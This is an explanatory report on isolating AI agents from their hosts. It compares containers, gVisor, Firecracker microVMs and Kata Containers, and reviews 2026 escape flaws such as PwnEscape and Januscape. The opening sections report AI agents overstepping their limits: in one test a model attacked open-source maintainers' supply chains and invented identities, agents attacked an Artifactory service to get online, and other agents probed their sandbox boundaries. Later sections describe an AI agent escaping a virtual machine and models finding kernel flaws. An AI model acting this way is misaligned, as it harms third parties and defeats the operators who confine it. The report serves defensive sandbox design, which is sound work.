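Two tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seem to contradict each other. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But AISI reported on 28 September that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that other people install) more often than previous OpenAI models.

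The two tests measure different things. AISI's result may reflect skill as well as inclination to attack, and Astra is more skilled than Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several zero-days in real systems that Sol did not identify, although most of the medium and hard challenges were too difficult for both models. Even if Astra were no more inclined to attack than earlier models, it might carry out more attacks, so the result doesn't show how much the inclination changed. The number of attacks matters more than the inclination to people whose software an agent might tamper with.

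Astra got a perfect score in OpenAI's test but not in AISI's, so the perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks. Socket, a security company, notes that OpenAI's documentation for Astra describes independent tests in which the model invented identities and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source projects. An operator who relaxes a sandbox because a model behaved well in one test is assuming that it will also behave well in a different situation.

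A stronger kernel boundary would do little against a supply-chain attack, because an agent can attempt one through a permitted network connection, as in AISI's July tests.

### Where the original case still holds

The claim about motive holds up fairly well, since METR lists passing a test, gaining useful access and helping other agents as motives, but not harming Hugging Face. The prediction drawn from that claim was wrong, because agents without a hostile purpose ran into a boundary, recognised it as one and looked for flaws in it.

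A light sandbox remains a reasonable choice when the model is poor at exploiting kernels and the job is short and achievable, as fixing a failing test usually is. The open-weight models tested in the previous section were poor at exploiting kernels. Such a model could make many mistakes, but ordinary sandbox rules can stop most of them, and any attempt to escape would probably fail.

When a model like Astra runs in an ordinary product, the safety of the same sandbox depends on how rarely the agent tries to escape. That risk may be acceptable for one developer whose laptop holds nothing very valuable. It is much harder to justify for a company that runs millions of agent sessions on machines shared between customers, because even a tiny rate would produce some attempts, and a single escape could expose many people's data.

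The case does not hold for training runs, cyber tests without safeguards, or capable agents that work for days on tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's agents were in these settings when they attacked the package service. Operators should plan for such agents as they would for a dedicated attacker.

A sandbox's limits can also lead an agent to misbehave. The agent with the spreadsheet attacked Artifactory because OpenAI's network rules had made its task impossible. An everyday agent that needs a blocked package is in a similar position, though with less time and usually less skill. Operators can reduce the incentive to break the rules by checking that a task is possible within the sandbox and giving the agent a way to report when it isn't. One agent in METR's records recognised a serious security breach and considered telling someone, but wrote "No user" and dropped the idea. OpenAI hasn't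 published a measurement of how much a reporting channel would help.

A sandbox may also stop being strong enough when the model inside it is upgraded. A developer might choose a process sandbox for a model that can't exploit a kernel, and the next automatic upgrade might replace that model with one that can, even though the work, the instructions and the laptop stay the same.

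## How microVMs and user-space kernels remove the shared kernel

An operator who doesn't want to depend on an agent's inclinations can put a second kernel between the agent and the host. Three open-source projects do this. gVisor, from Google, is a user-space kernel. Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs microVMs. Kata Containers puts an ordinary container inside a virtual machine. They differ in what happens when the agent repairing the failing test opens the test file or sends a network packet to download a missing package.

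### In a container, the host's kernel does all the work

In an ordinary container, the agent's process makes both requests directly to the host's kernel. The kernel finds the test file in the container's file tree, checks the permissions and reads it from disk or the page cache. For the download, the kernel sets up the connection, builds the packet and moves it from the container's virtual network card to the real one. An attacker who takes over any of this kernel code controls the host.

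*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that a typical Ubuntu installation from 2015 needed 224 different system calls to run without problems, so even a strict system-call filter has to leave much of the kernel reachable. With gVisor or a microVM, the agent's software can still make most of these calls, but a different kernel handles them instead of the host's.

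### gVisor answers the agent's requests itself

The main part of gVisor is the Sentry, which acts as a Linux kernel for the agent but runs on the host as an ordinary program. Its developers rewrote much of Linux from scratch in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. gVisor intercepts each system call the agent's process makes, and the Sentry handles it. For example, gVisor's introduction for security researchers explains that when a process requests its own identification number, the Sentry looks it up in its own list without involving the host.

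Opening the test file takes more steps, because the project folder is on the host's disk and the Sentry cannot see any of the host's files at first. A second program, the Gofer, has slightly more privileges and can open the files that the operator mounted. It passes the Sentry a handle to the open file, and the Sentry reads the file by making its own request to the host's kernel. Edera notes that in current versions the Gofer by default gives the Sentry handles it can use to open further files itself, which is faster. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, operators can turn this off so that the Gofer performs every file operation.

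For the download, the Sentry's own network code sets up the connection and builds the packets. It writes the packets to a virtual network card, and the host's kernel forwards them.

An attacker who takes over the Sentry controls everything in the sandbox, but on the host has only a process with very few permissions, which normally can't start other programs or open network connections. Taking over the Gofer gives access to the files the operator gave the container. To get further, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that the compromised process can still reach. gVisor's developers argue that this makes an escape hard, because the Sentry and Linux share no code and so are unlikely to have the same flaw.

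An attacker may still be able to reach the second flaw, the 15-year-old GhostLock. It is in the code that handles the requests threads use to wait for one another, and the Sentry still makes such requests to the host. The Sentry's filter might block the particular form GhostLock needs, but it can't block all such requests without stopping the Sentry from working.

### Firecracker gives the agent a simulated computer

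Firecracker and KVM together make up the hypervisor. KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that uses the processor's virtualization features, runs the guest. Firecracker is the monitor, an ordinary program on the host that simulates the guest's devices, and each microVM has its own copy. It simulates only a disk, a network card, a serial port and a keyboard controller. According to LWN, the keyboard has a single key, which the guest uses to request a restart. QEMU, the general-purpose monitor that Firecracker replaces, simulates more than 40 devices.

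When the agent opens the test file, the guest kernel looks up the name, checks the permissions and searches its own page cache. If the file isn't there, the guest kernel requests numbered blocks from its virtual disk. Firecracker uses the host's kernel to read those blocks from a disk image, a single large file on the host. The host's kernel never has to look up the test file's name or interpret the guest's file system. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security, to keep guests away from the host's file-system code, which is large and complex.

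The guest kernel also builds the packets for the download. According to Browserbase's *what is firecracker*, the guest puts each packet in a queue in memory shared with Firecracker, which passes it to a TAP device, a virtual network card whose other end is in the host's kernel. The host's kernel then forwards the packet, as it does for gVisor.

### What a kernel exploit gains inside a microVM

Suppose the downloaded package carries an exploit for a flaw in the guest kernel. As in a container, the exploit changes the kernel's records so that the agent's process runs as root. But these are the guest kernel's records, in the guest's memory. The processor translates every memory address the guest uses through a table that KVM controls. That table covers only the memory assigned to this microVM, so even the guest kernel has no address for the host's records. If the guest kernel tries an operation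 that guests aren't allowed to perform, the processor stops the guest and hands control to KVM.

The developer's photographs are not on the virtual disk, so changing the guest's records cannot reveal them. A page-cache flaw such as Copy Fail alters only the guest's cached copy of a file. If an exploit fails and crashes the guest kernel, as often happened in SandboxEscapeBench, only that microVM stops.

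The attacker does gain full control of the guest, including every file and password in it. They can also send malformed requests to the virtual disk and network card, which an ordinary process in the guest can't do, so a kernel exploit can be the first step of a longer attack. AWS plans for this by treating the guest kernel as untrusted from the start. On Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs, AWS also replaces each microVM after at most 12 hours, which limits how long an intruder can stay in one.

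### How the jailer confines Firecracker

A flaw in Firecracker's simulated devices could let a guest run code inside the Firecracker process on the host. The jailer, a separate program, limits what an attacker could do from there. The guide *The jailer* (2021) lists its steps. The jailer creates a new file tree that holds little more than the Firecracker program, the microVM's own disk image and the device files for KVM and networking. It can also move the process into a separate network namespace. It then switches from root to an ordinary user account and starts Firecracker. The earlier steps need root privileges, which the process gives up before the guest runs any code.

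A system-call filter further limits the Firecracker process. Agache and colleagues report that it allowed 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 device-control requests, most of them needed for KVM. If the operator also gives each microVM its own user account, a compromised Firecracker process can't open another microVM's disk image.

The jailer effectively puts Firecracker in a very strict container. An attacker who breaks in through the device code still needs a kernel exploit, which must work through a much narrower filter than the one around an ordinary container. But the jailer doesn't help against a flaw in KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. An attacker could use such a flaw to go straight from the guest to control of the host.

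### Kata Containers puts the container inside the guest

Kata Containers replaces the usual container runtime in Kubernetes, so an operator can keep the same images and tools. The agent's process runs in a container inside a virtual machine, and the guest kernel enforces the container's limits.

Kata Containers' *threat model* describes two ways to get files into the guest. The first is a virtual disk, where file requests take the same route as in Firecracker. The second is a shared folder, where the guest sends each file operation to a helper program on the host, which carries it out in the host's file system. A shared folder suits a project that the developer also wants to edit, but it exposes the file-system code that Firecracker's designers kept away from guests. An attacker who took over the helper would gain whatever access it has to the host's files. Network packets normally leave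 through a TAP device, as in Firecracker.

Kata can use different monitors. It supports Firecracker, according to Firecracker's project description, but Agache and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Kata was based on QEMU. An operator therefore can't tell from the name Kata alone how much code stands between the guest and the host.

An attacker who exploits the kernel from the inner container gains control of the guest kernel but, as Unikraft points out, only of that one virtual machine. The inner container is mainly for packaging and adds little protection against kernel exploits. An escape from it exposes whatever else is in the same virtual machine. Lambda originally ran each customer's programs in separate containers inside one virtual machine, so a kernel exploit could have exposed that customer's other programs but not those of other customers.

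### What the operator still has to trust

Unikraft, which sells virtual machines, estimates that a virtual machine's security depends on about 250,000 lines of hypervisor code, while a container's depends on about 40 million lines, nearly all in the Linux kernel. This ratio of 160 to 1 exaggerates the difference. The 40 million lines include the whole Linux source code, even drivers for hardware that a particular host doesn't have. The 250,000 lines leave out the monitor, which in 2020 was about 50,000 lines for Firecracker and over 1.4 million for QEMU. They also leave out the host kernel's disk and network code, which every microVM still uses.

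*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) measured how much of the host's kernel each design uses. It recorded which lines of the kernel ran at least once during four tests of processor, network, memory and file performance.

| | Ordinary process | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host system calls allowed, out of about 350 | All | All but 44 | 53 | 36 |
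| Lines of host kernel code that ran | 63,163 | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |

gVisor used slightly more host kernel code than a container did, but that code ran during ordinary work, and an attacker would look for requests that ordinary programs seldom make. A container allows most of those requests, while gVisor and Firecracker allow very few. Agache and colleagues cite a study that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and say that in their experience this is largely the code a monitor uses. The host kernel code that remains exposed is therefore probably safer than average, though PwnEscape was a flaw in this sort of shared networking code.

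All four designs also depend on the processor. gVisor's *Security Model* describes an earlier flaw that a program could exploit just by running, without making any particular system call. It affected Xen, a widely used hypervisor, as well as ordinary kernels. Secrets can also leak between programs that share a processor, and a second kernel doesn't prevent that.

### Choosing between gVisor and a microVM

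gVisor simulates no hardware devices, so an attacker has no device code to exploit. Firecracker needs fewer of the host's system calls, and Anjali and colleagues judged its limits on them slightly stricter. gVisor's own documentation points both ways. Its introduction calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, while its *Security Model* warns readers not to assume that virtualization hardware makes a system more secure. A microVM with the jailer seems to have a small advantage on these measurements, but they are six years old and count exposed code, not flaws. The difference between either design and an ordinary container is much larger.

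The choice between gVisor and a microVM will often depend on practical differences, such as which software each can run. gVisor's developers have to write their own version of every Linux feature, and in late 2019 the Sentry supported 237 of about 350 system calls. A program that needs a missing feature won't run properly. A microVM runs a real Linux kernel, and Agache and colleagues found no software that failed in one except software that needs specific hardware.

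Agents may need that compatibility more than most programs do. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) says that coding agents often need to build and run their own containers, which an ordinary container can't safely let them do. This was one reason Docker chose microVMs for its agent product. MicroVMs have compatibility problems too. The post describes a build in a microVM on an Apple computer that partly failed because a library was written for memory blocks of a different size. Fedora Magazine warns that the microVM software it describes starts everything as root, even if the container's settings name another user, and that the default memory is so small that the system may kill programs.

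A microVM also needs the processor's virtualization features, and these aren't always available on a rented cloud machine, which is usually a virtual machine itself. AWS runs Lambda's microVMs on whole physical servers. gVisor's default mode needs no virtualization support, so it works on almost any rented machine. gVisor also has a KVM-based mode, but its *Performance Guide* says this mode runs poorly inside another virtual machine.

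Firecracker's developers removed support for graphics processors, which many machine-learning programs need. Google's Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes, which is based on gVisor, does support them, according to Techzine's *Google introduces Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes*. But if the agent can send requests to the host's graphics driver, the operator has to trust that driver too. Unikraft lists two escapes through NVIDIA's toolkit for connecting containers to graphics processors, one with a severity score of 9.0. An agent repairing a test rarely needs a graphics processor, so it's better not to provide one.

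### What a second kernel costs

In the best-known measurements, *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared gVisor with ordinary Docker containers, and Agache and colleagues (2020) compared Firecracker with the physical machine it ran on.

| Measurement | For comparison | With the second kernel |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor, 2019: start and remove a container | 1.01 seconds | 1.12 seconds |
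| gVisor, 2019: open and close a file on the host | 2.4 microseconds | 518 microseconds |
| gVisor, 2019: speed of a 1 GB download | 100% | About 34% |
| Firecracker, 2020: small disk reads per second | Over 340,000 | About 13,000 |
| Firecracker, 2020: network speed, one connection | 44 Gb/s | About 15 Gb/s |

Firecracker started a microVM in under 125 milliseconds. Each one used about 3 MB beyond the memory assigned to the guest, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. The fast start depended partly on a stripped-down guest kernel, and Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer in the same test. Disk reads were slow because Firecracker handled them one at a time, a limitation its developers expected to fix.

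Some of these results are out of date. Opening a file was 216 times slower in gVisor because each request had to go through the Gofer, and the newer default described above avoids much of that work. gVisor (2021) reported that at Ant, a Chinese payments company, intercepting a system call added about 800 nanoseconds of overhead, compared with about 70 nanoseconds for a call to an ordinary Linux kernel. Calls that the Sentry handled itself took several microseconds in total, comparable to ordinary Linux. The extra overhead would add about 0.7 seconds to a command that makes a million system calls. Pure calculation runs at full speed in gVisor, and an agent that mostly waits for its model would hardly be affected, but installing a package with thousands of small files might be noticeably slower.

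Newer figures come from vendors and individual users, who didn't test the designs side by side. Fedora Magazine says microVMs start in hundreds of milliseconds. Techzine reports that Google's Agent Sandbox can provide a sandbox in under a second if the operator keeps some running in advance, which is 90% faster than starting one from scratch. That implies a start from scratch takes up to 10 seconds, much of it probably due to Kubernetes rather than gVisor. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, says programs in Firecracker run about 2 to 8% slower than on the physical machine.

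The Docker post reports building the same website in 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in a microVM, and attributes the difference to chance. The test appears to have used an Apple computer, where Docker already runs Linux containers in a virtual machine. If so, it compared one virtual machine with another and shows little about how much adding one slows a build. It does suggest that a developer who uses Docker on a Mac wouldn't notice much of a slowdown.

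### What agent products use in 2026

| Product | Boundary around the agent's code | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM, with Docker's own monitor | The developer's computer |
| Google's Agent Sandbox | gVisor, with Kata Containers as an option | A Kubernetes cluster |
| Modal | gVisor | Modal's cloud service |
| E2B | Firecracker | E2B's cloud service |
| Northflank | Kata Containers | Northflank's cloud service |

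None of these five products lets the agent's code make system calls directly to the host's kernel. Two of them use gVisor, which doesn't create a virtual machine in its default mode, so the Docker post overstates when it concludes that the whole industry now puts containers inside virtual machines. Techzine is the source for Google's product, and the Docker post is the source for the others.

The protection built into coding agents is usually lighter. According to Fedora Magazine, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use lightweight sandboxes as one layer of defence, sometimes with bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap uses namespaces, so the agent's code still shares the host's kernel. Developers can add a stronger boundary themselves with Docker Sandboxes, which supports eight agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Since July 2026, OpenAI has required microVMs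 in the research environment involved in the Hugging Face incident.

### What a second kernel doesn't change

None of these designs protects the files that the operator shares with the agent. Docker Sandboxes shares the developer's real project folder with the microVM. That folder can contain Git hooks, small programs that the version-control tool Git runs automatically, for example when the developer saves a new version of the project. If the agent writes a harmful hook, the hook runs on the host with the developer's permissions the next time the developer uses Git there. Git's usual list of changes doesn't include hooks, so the Docker post recommends checking for them after each session and treating the agent's work like a contribution from a stranger.

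A second kernel also forwards any packet that the network rules allow. Docker Sandboxes sends web traffic through a program on the host that blocks forbidden sites, and under its strictest policy the operator has to approve each site. But the program filters only by site, so an agent that is allowed to download code from GitHub can also publish the project's secrets there. The agent may also reach services that have security flaws. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that an attacker doesn't need to escape a sandbox if it can exploit a service over the network. OpenAI's agents got online this way, through Artifactory.

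Removing the shared kernel does not limit what an agent can do with its credentials. Docker keeps login keys on the host and adds them to the agent's outgoing requests, so the agent never has a copy to leak. This is safer than putting the keys in the sandbox, but the agent can still use them for anything they allow.

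## Where the microVM boundary has failed

A microVM has its own kernel, but the host's kernel still forwards its packets. In August 2026, Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found a flaw in that forwarding code and named it PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999). The flaw let a program in a guest read the host's memory, and in a later demonstration Yibelo used it to run code on the host as root.

### Vercel's contest

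Yibelo found the flaw during a contest held by Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes for agents' code. From 18 August to 1 September, Vercel (2026) offered outside researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking its sandbox. It offered at most $50,000 per report, for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data, and researchers had to demonstrate the break on a running sandbox. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called the contest a response to the summer's incidents, in which agents from several AI developers attacked outside companies.

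Vercel rents whole physical servers from AWS and gives each sandbox its own Firecracker microVM. The customer's code runs in a container inside the microVM, but Vercel treats that container as a convenience and doesn't rely on it for security. An escape that reached only the guest kernel earned nothing, because Vercel assumes the attacker already controls that kernel and is trying to reach the host.

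The second layer of the design is a firewall on the host, where code in the guest can't switch it off. It checks each outgoing connection against the customer's list of allowed destinations and, like Docker Sandboxes, can add login keys to outgoing requests. Vercel argues that a sandbox needs both layers.

Before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer directed an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, a program that feeds malformed input to other software to find bugs.

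### A shared kernel for the traffic

The two layers are less independent than they look, because the host kernel handles the guest's packets for both. The PwnEscape bug was in this code. In general terms, the kernel checked a packet from a guest, later changed the packet using information the guest supplied, and kept relying on the first check. The kernel could then read or write memory that didn't belong to the packet.

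iTnews reports that the flaw was in neither Firecracker nor KVM, so an operator could run both without a single bug and still be exposed. Gerke, in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, says the kernel's developers traced it to a version of Linux from 2008. Forwarding code runs constantly on any host with guests, but ordinary programs don't send packets malformed in this way, which may be why the flaw lasted 18 years.

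The Linux kernel security team scored PwnEscape 9.3 out of 10. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8, because they assumed an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. That requirement hardly matters for an agent sandbox, since operators often let an agent run as root in its guest, and an agent without root might gain it through a flaw in the guest kernel.

### What the researchers showed on which machines

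The first reports claimed more than the companies involved had described by the end of October. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reported Rauch's announcement that Vercel had confirmed "a KVM zero day". The notice of Yibelo's award described an escape from the microVM to the host, followed by control over other customers' sandboxes.

| Machines | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel's production servers | A guest read small pieces of the host's memory | Vercel and pwn.ai |
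| pwn.ai's own lab machines | Code in a guest ran on the host as root | pwn.ai |
| AWS's EC2, Lambda and Fargate services | Not affected | AWS |

Clubic reports that Vercel confirmed the memory leak and that the full takeover took place on the researchers' lab machines. According to Gerke, Vercel put the leak at about 32 bytes per packet. That is enough to hold an encryption key, and a guest can send the packet repeatedly. The leak alone may explain the $50,000 award, since Vercel's rules offered the top sum for either reading or changing another customer's data.

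AWS's statement of 15 October is consistent with Vercel's, because Vercel rents bare-metal servers from EC2 and runs Firecracker on them itself, so it is presumably responsible for maintaining their host kernel. Desde Linux's *PwnEscape* reports the researchers' view that the flaw was not a mistake in Vercel's configuration, and that Vercel identified and warned other affected providers.

In the lab demonstration, Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without the jailer, so the process his exploit took over already had root's powers on the host. With the jailer, the same exploit would have given him only an ordinary user's privileges and access to very few system calls.

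A determined attacker might still have gotten past the jailer. The researchers also reported writing to selected parts of the host kernel's memory, according to Cybernews. An attacker with enough control over those writes could try to remove the jailer's limits, as a kernel exploit removes a container's. The published demonstration didn't go that far, so it is uncertain how much risk a properly configured Firecracker host faced beyond the memory leak.

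### Fixing the host

Linux's network developers accepted a fix on 8 October, and it entered the mainline kernel on 14 October. Yibelo had found the flaw during the contest, at least five weeks before the kernel was fixed. Michael S. Tsirkin, the developer responsible for the change, calls it an additional safeguard and says a fuller check of what guests send is still to come, so other flaws of this kind may remain.

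By the end of October, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixed kernels and Red Hat had fixed some of its products, while SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs. The faulty code runs on the host, so customers who rent a virtual machine can't fix it by updating the guest and have to wait for their provider. The German provider Netcup began restarting its servers with a fixed kernel. Hetzner, also German, first installed a temporary filter that didn't require a restart.

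Neither Clubic nor Cybernews found confirmed malicious use of PwnEscape.

### Januscape, a flaw in KVM itself

Another flaw, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), was in the KVM code that tracks guests' memory on x86 processors. It was a use-after-free, meaning that the kernel kept using memory it had already released. OVHcloud, a cloud company with tens of thousands of affected servers and about a million virtual machines, describes the flaw in *Patch-Kampagne für CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape)*. Its engineers could crash an unpatched host in about two minutes. In the worst case, an attacker could take control of the host.

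The exploit needed nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines, so turning that feature off blocked the exploit. OVHcloud left it on because it couldn't see which customers used it and because it needed the feature to move running virtual machines between servers. The choice is usually easier for the operator of an agent sandbox, because an agent doing a task like repairing a test doesn't need nested virtualization.

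Januscape became public on 6 July 2026. OVHcloud received the warning on 7 July, tested a fixed kernel that evening and finished the rollout, including the restarts, within a week. It installed the fixed kernel everywhere before it began the restarts, so any host that an attacker crashed in the meantime would come back up with the fix.

Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Januscape, received $250,000 from kvmCTF, Google's reward programme for flaws in KVM. No code for taking over a host was public during the patching campaign, but OVHcloud thought a researcher would eventually write some.

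### An agent against an ordinary virtual machine

By late August, an AI model had written a working exploit for Januscape. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, used the exploit for the first of the three escapes that Dinaburg described. Dinaburg, who worked at the security company Trail of Bits, had preview access to the model and tested it against the virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox on his Linux computer.

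Dinaburg asked the agent to read a file on the host. CyberInsider reports that the agent could download software, study source code and build its own tools. After the first escape, Dinaburg installed every available update. The agent then combined a published vulnerability with a bug whose fix nobody had classified as a security matter and hadn't reached his distribution. He rebuilt the virtual machine software from the newest source code, and the agent escaped again with a chain that included several zero-days. The work took roughly 12 hours and included many dead ends, according to PentesterLab (2026).

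The agent therefore escaped despite full patching. This is a serious result, even though it comes from one researcher's test of one machine. The task made an escape attempt certain, and the agent could find a usable flaw itself when no published one remained.

The result doesn't apply directly to microVMs, because Dinaburg used QEMU, which simulates far more devices than Firecracker does. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses Dinaburg's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface, and that even running one with a display adds to it. Firecracker has no display, so this conclusion partly supports using microVMs. But the first escape went through the host's kernel, which a microVM also depends on.

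Firecracker's own code has had flaws too. AWS's April bulletin, *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), describes a flaw that could let a guest with root privileges make Firecracker write outside a block of memory. This could crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, let the guest run code on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), from January, describes a flaw that could make the jailer overwrite files on the host. AWS describes the jailer as a second line of defence, so a flaw there matters most when an attacker has already found another flaw.

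### What it costs to find an escape

According to pwn.ai, finding PwnEscape took three days and less than $700 of model use. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol inside Omega-Pwn, their own experimental software for automated security research. People directed the search, tested the model's hypotheses and confirmed the results.

The $700 figure comes from the company, which builds such a tool and so benefits from a low number. It covers payments for the model but not the researchers' time, which probably cost much more. Clubic connects the three days and the $700 with finding the flaw, and the exploit that gained root came later, so the whole escape may have cost more. Other contestants presumably spent money and found nothing, and including them would raise the average cost of finding a flaw.

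Even with these corrections, the discovery was cheap compared with the reward. If each search costs $700 and a success wins $50,000, a team covers its model costs when one search in 71 succeeds. Labour costs raise the success rate needed to break even, but a well-organised attacker could still afford many failures.

A bounty is a poor guide to what an attack costs, because the organiser sets the amount in advance according to its budget and how much it wants the reports. Vercel's maximum for a flaw affecting many cloud providers was $50,000, while TyphoonPWN, a hacking contest, has offered $70,000 for a flaw that makes an ordinary Linux user root. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape. These differences are too large and too irregular to reflect how hard the flaws were to find.

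A paid bounty shows that at least one team could find a flaw and thought the search worthwhile, but an unclaimed bounty shows much less because capable researchers may not have tried, or may have preferred to sell what they found elsewhere. One engineer claimed online that Yibelo's flaw would fetch $1 million on the underground market, but gave no evidence of such a sale. Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, suggested a common fund to reward the discovery of flaws that affect everybody.

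The reward also doesn't measure how much effort a second attacker would need. Adel Ka, who leads a security team at Perplexity AI, said his team rediscovered PwnEscape in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of the bounty notice. The name of the interface between guest and host was enough of a hint for their AI assistant. Yibelo replied that the search became much easier once developers were discussing the problem on public mailing lists. Either way, an operator can't assume that a flaw stays hard to find until somebody publishes an exploit.

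OpenAI has published figures from much larger searches for kernel flaws in general. iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root* (2026) reports that in October an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 separate Linux flaws, each of which lets an ordinary user become root. The run took 10 days and cost $1.21 million, or $1,279 per flaw. A similar run with GPT-5.6 Sol in July found 166 flaws at about $3,094 each. Unlike the figure for PwnEscape, these averages include the cost of unsuccessful candidates.

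Few of the 948 flaws are likely to allow an escape from a virtual machine. OpenAI's agents searched the part of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code, and tested their exploits on a standard desktop version of Linux. The flaws are a greater threat to containers. If only one in ten worked from a default container on an unpatched host, attackers would still have about 95 ways to escape.

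### How the record compares with that of containers

At least six kernel flaws that became public in 2026 reportedly allow container escapes. TryHackMe (2026) says Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia can be used this way, and Digital Magazin's *Linux-Kernel-Lücke* says CVE-2026-23111 can be under some conditions. The other two are GhostLock and CVE-2026-53362, which OpenAI's agents used. The table lists these six alongside the two host-kernel flaws that let guests escape from virtual machines.

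| | Containers | Virtual machines on KVM, including microVMs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel flaws of 2026 with a reported escape | At least six | Two, PwnEscape and Januscape |
| What the attacker needs | Usually only the ability to run programs in the container, though hardening blocks some exploits | For PwnEscape, a virtual network card of a common type. For Januscape, nested virtualization |
| Use outside the lab | Active attacks with Copy Fail, and the July incident at OpenAI | A memory leak on Vercel's servers during an authorised contest |
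| Where the operator installs the fix | The host's kernel | The host's kernel |

The counts are small and depend on where researchers looked. They also leave out the zero-days in Dinaburg's test and the flaws in Firecracker's own code. The exposure formula from the section on kernel exploits gives a rough comparison. If an operator takes a week to install each fix, the host is exposed about 11% of the time with six flaws a year and about 4% with two. Turning off nested virtualization removes Januscape from the count and lowers the 4% to about 2%.

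MicroVMs don't clearly let operators patch faster, because with or without them the operator has to update the host's kernel and usually restart the host. For one of the spring's kernel flaws, AWS (2026) scheduled patched versions of its container services for dates between 19 and 26 May. OVHcloud took a week to patch Januscape, and two major distributions hadn't finished patching PwnEscape more than two weeks after the mainline fix. A microVM does save the operator from many urgent updates, since a flaw like Copy Fail in the guest kernel doesn't by itself endanger the host.

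IT-Administrator's *NoisyTCP* describes another old flaw in Linux's network code, which came to light in November and was also reported by Kim. The bug dates from 2015 and lets an attacker without an account crash a Linux machine over the network. The kernel project fixed it on 3 November. Kim crashed servers inside virtual machines in five seconds to two minutes, but needed about 14 hours on one quiet physical server. A second way of using the flaw might do more than crash the machine, but it is much harder to trigger.

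NoisyTCP can stop a machine that accepts connections, but it doesn't let an attacker escape a sandbox. If it hits the host instead of a guest, it stops every sandbox on that host rather than just one. A host that forwards its guests' packets but accepts no connections from them should be much harder to attack this way.

### Are microVMs the standard, and did 2026 break them?

Vercel, which has a product to sell, says in its announcement that the microVM "has become the standard way" to run untrusted code for agents. That is roughly true of companies that rent out sandboxes, if Kata's virtual machines count as microVMs, although Google and Modal use gVisor. It isn't true of agents in general, because coding agents on developers' own computers mostly run in lighter sandboxes or in none.

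Cybernews overstated the evidence in October when it wrote that PwnEscape "leaves no security boundary between guests and hosts". AWS's own services weren't affected, the full takeover happened on lab machines without the jailer, and a kernel update blocks the published attack. An over-eager agent repairing a test would still find a patched microVM much harder to escape than a container, because the microVM exposes much less code.

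A dedicated attacker is less likely to escape a microVM than a container, but the odds are better than they were a year earlier. Before 2026, an operator could reasonably assume that only intelligence agencies and a few specialists could escape a well-maintained microVM. Yibelo's team found a way into Vercel's host memory in days, using a model that anyone could rent. An operator who expects that kind of attacker should assume that a microVM will occasionally fail, keep other customers' secrets off the same host where possible, and enforce the most important network rules on a separate machine, since an attacker who takes over the host can bypass its firewall.

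## What physical separation adds

An attacker who escapes from a microVM can use whatever is on the host and whatever the host can reach over the network. Separate hardware can greatly reduce what the attacker gains by escaping, though it doesn't make the escape harder.

An operator can reserve a physical machine for one tenant (a single customer or team) or for jobs of one risk level. The operator can also put such machines on a separate network that connects to other systems only through a few gateways that check traffic. An air gap removes every network link to other systems.

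### A machine for one tenant or one risk level

A developer could run the agent on an old laptop that holds only the project. An agent that broke out of its container there would find no photographs or mail. In a data centre, an escape from a microVM on a single-tenant server exposes no other customer's data, and a failed exploit that crashes the server doesn't interrupt anyone else's work.

The tenant of a dedicated server may be the sandbox provider rather than one of its customers. Vercel rents whole servers from AWS, so it doesn't share them with AWS's other customers, but it puts sandboxes from different customers of its own on the same server. A company that wants a server to itself has to arrange that with the service that starts its sandboxes.

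The main cost of physical separation is idle hardware, and the amount depends heavily on how finely the operator divides the work. Suppose a company runs 300 agent sessions at once and each server has room for 100. If all sessions can share, three servers are enough. If 250 sessions are ordinary, 40 handle sensitive data and 10 are cyber tests, keeping those groups apart takes five servers. Giving every session its own server takes 300. Grouping sessions by risk keeps the most dangerous jobs away from the most valuable data with far fewer servers than full separation, although an escape still exposes other jobs in the same group.

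Running the agent on a separate machine does not restrict its network access. The old laptop can still reach the other computers on the developer's home network, and any login the developer gives the agent still works from the laptop.

### Why virtual machines on one processor can leak

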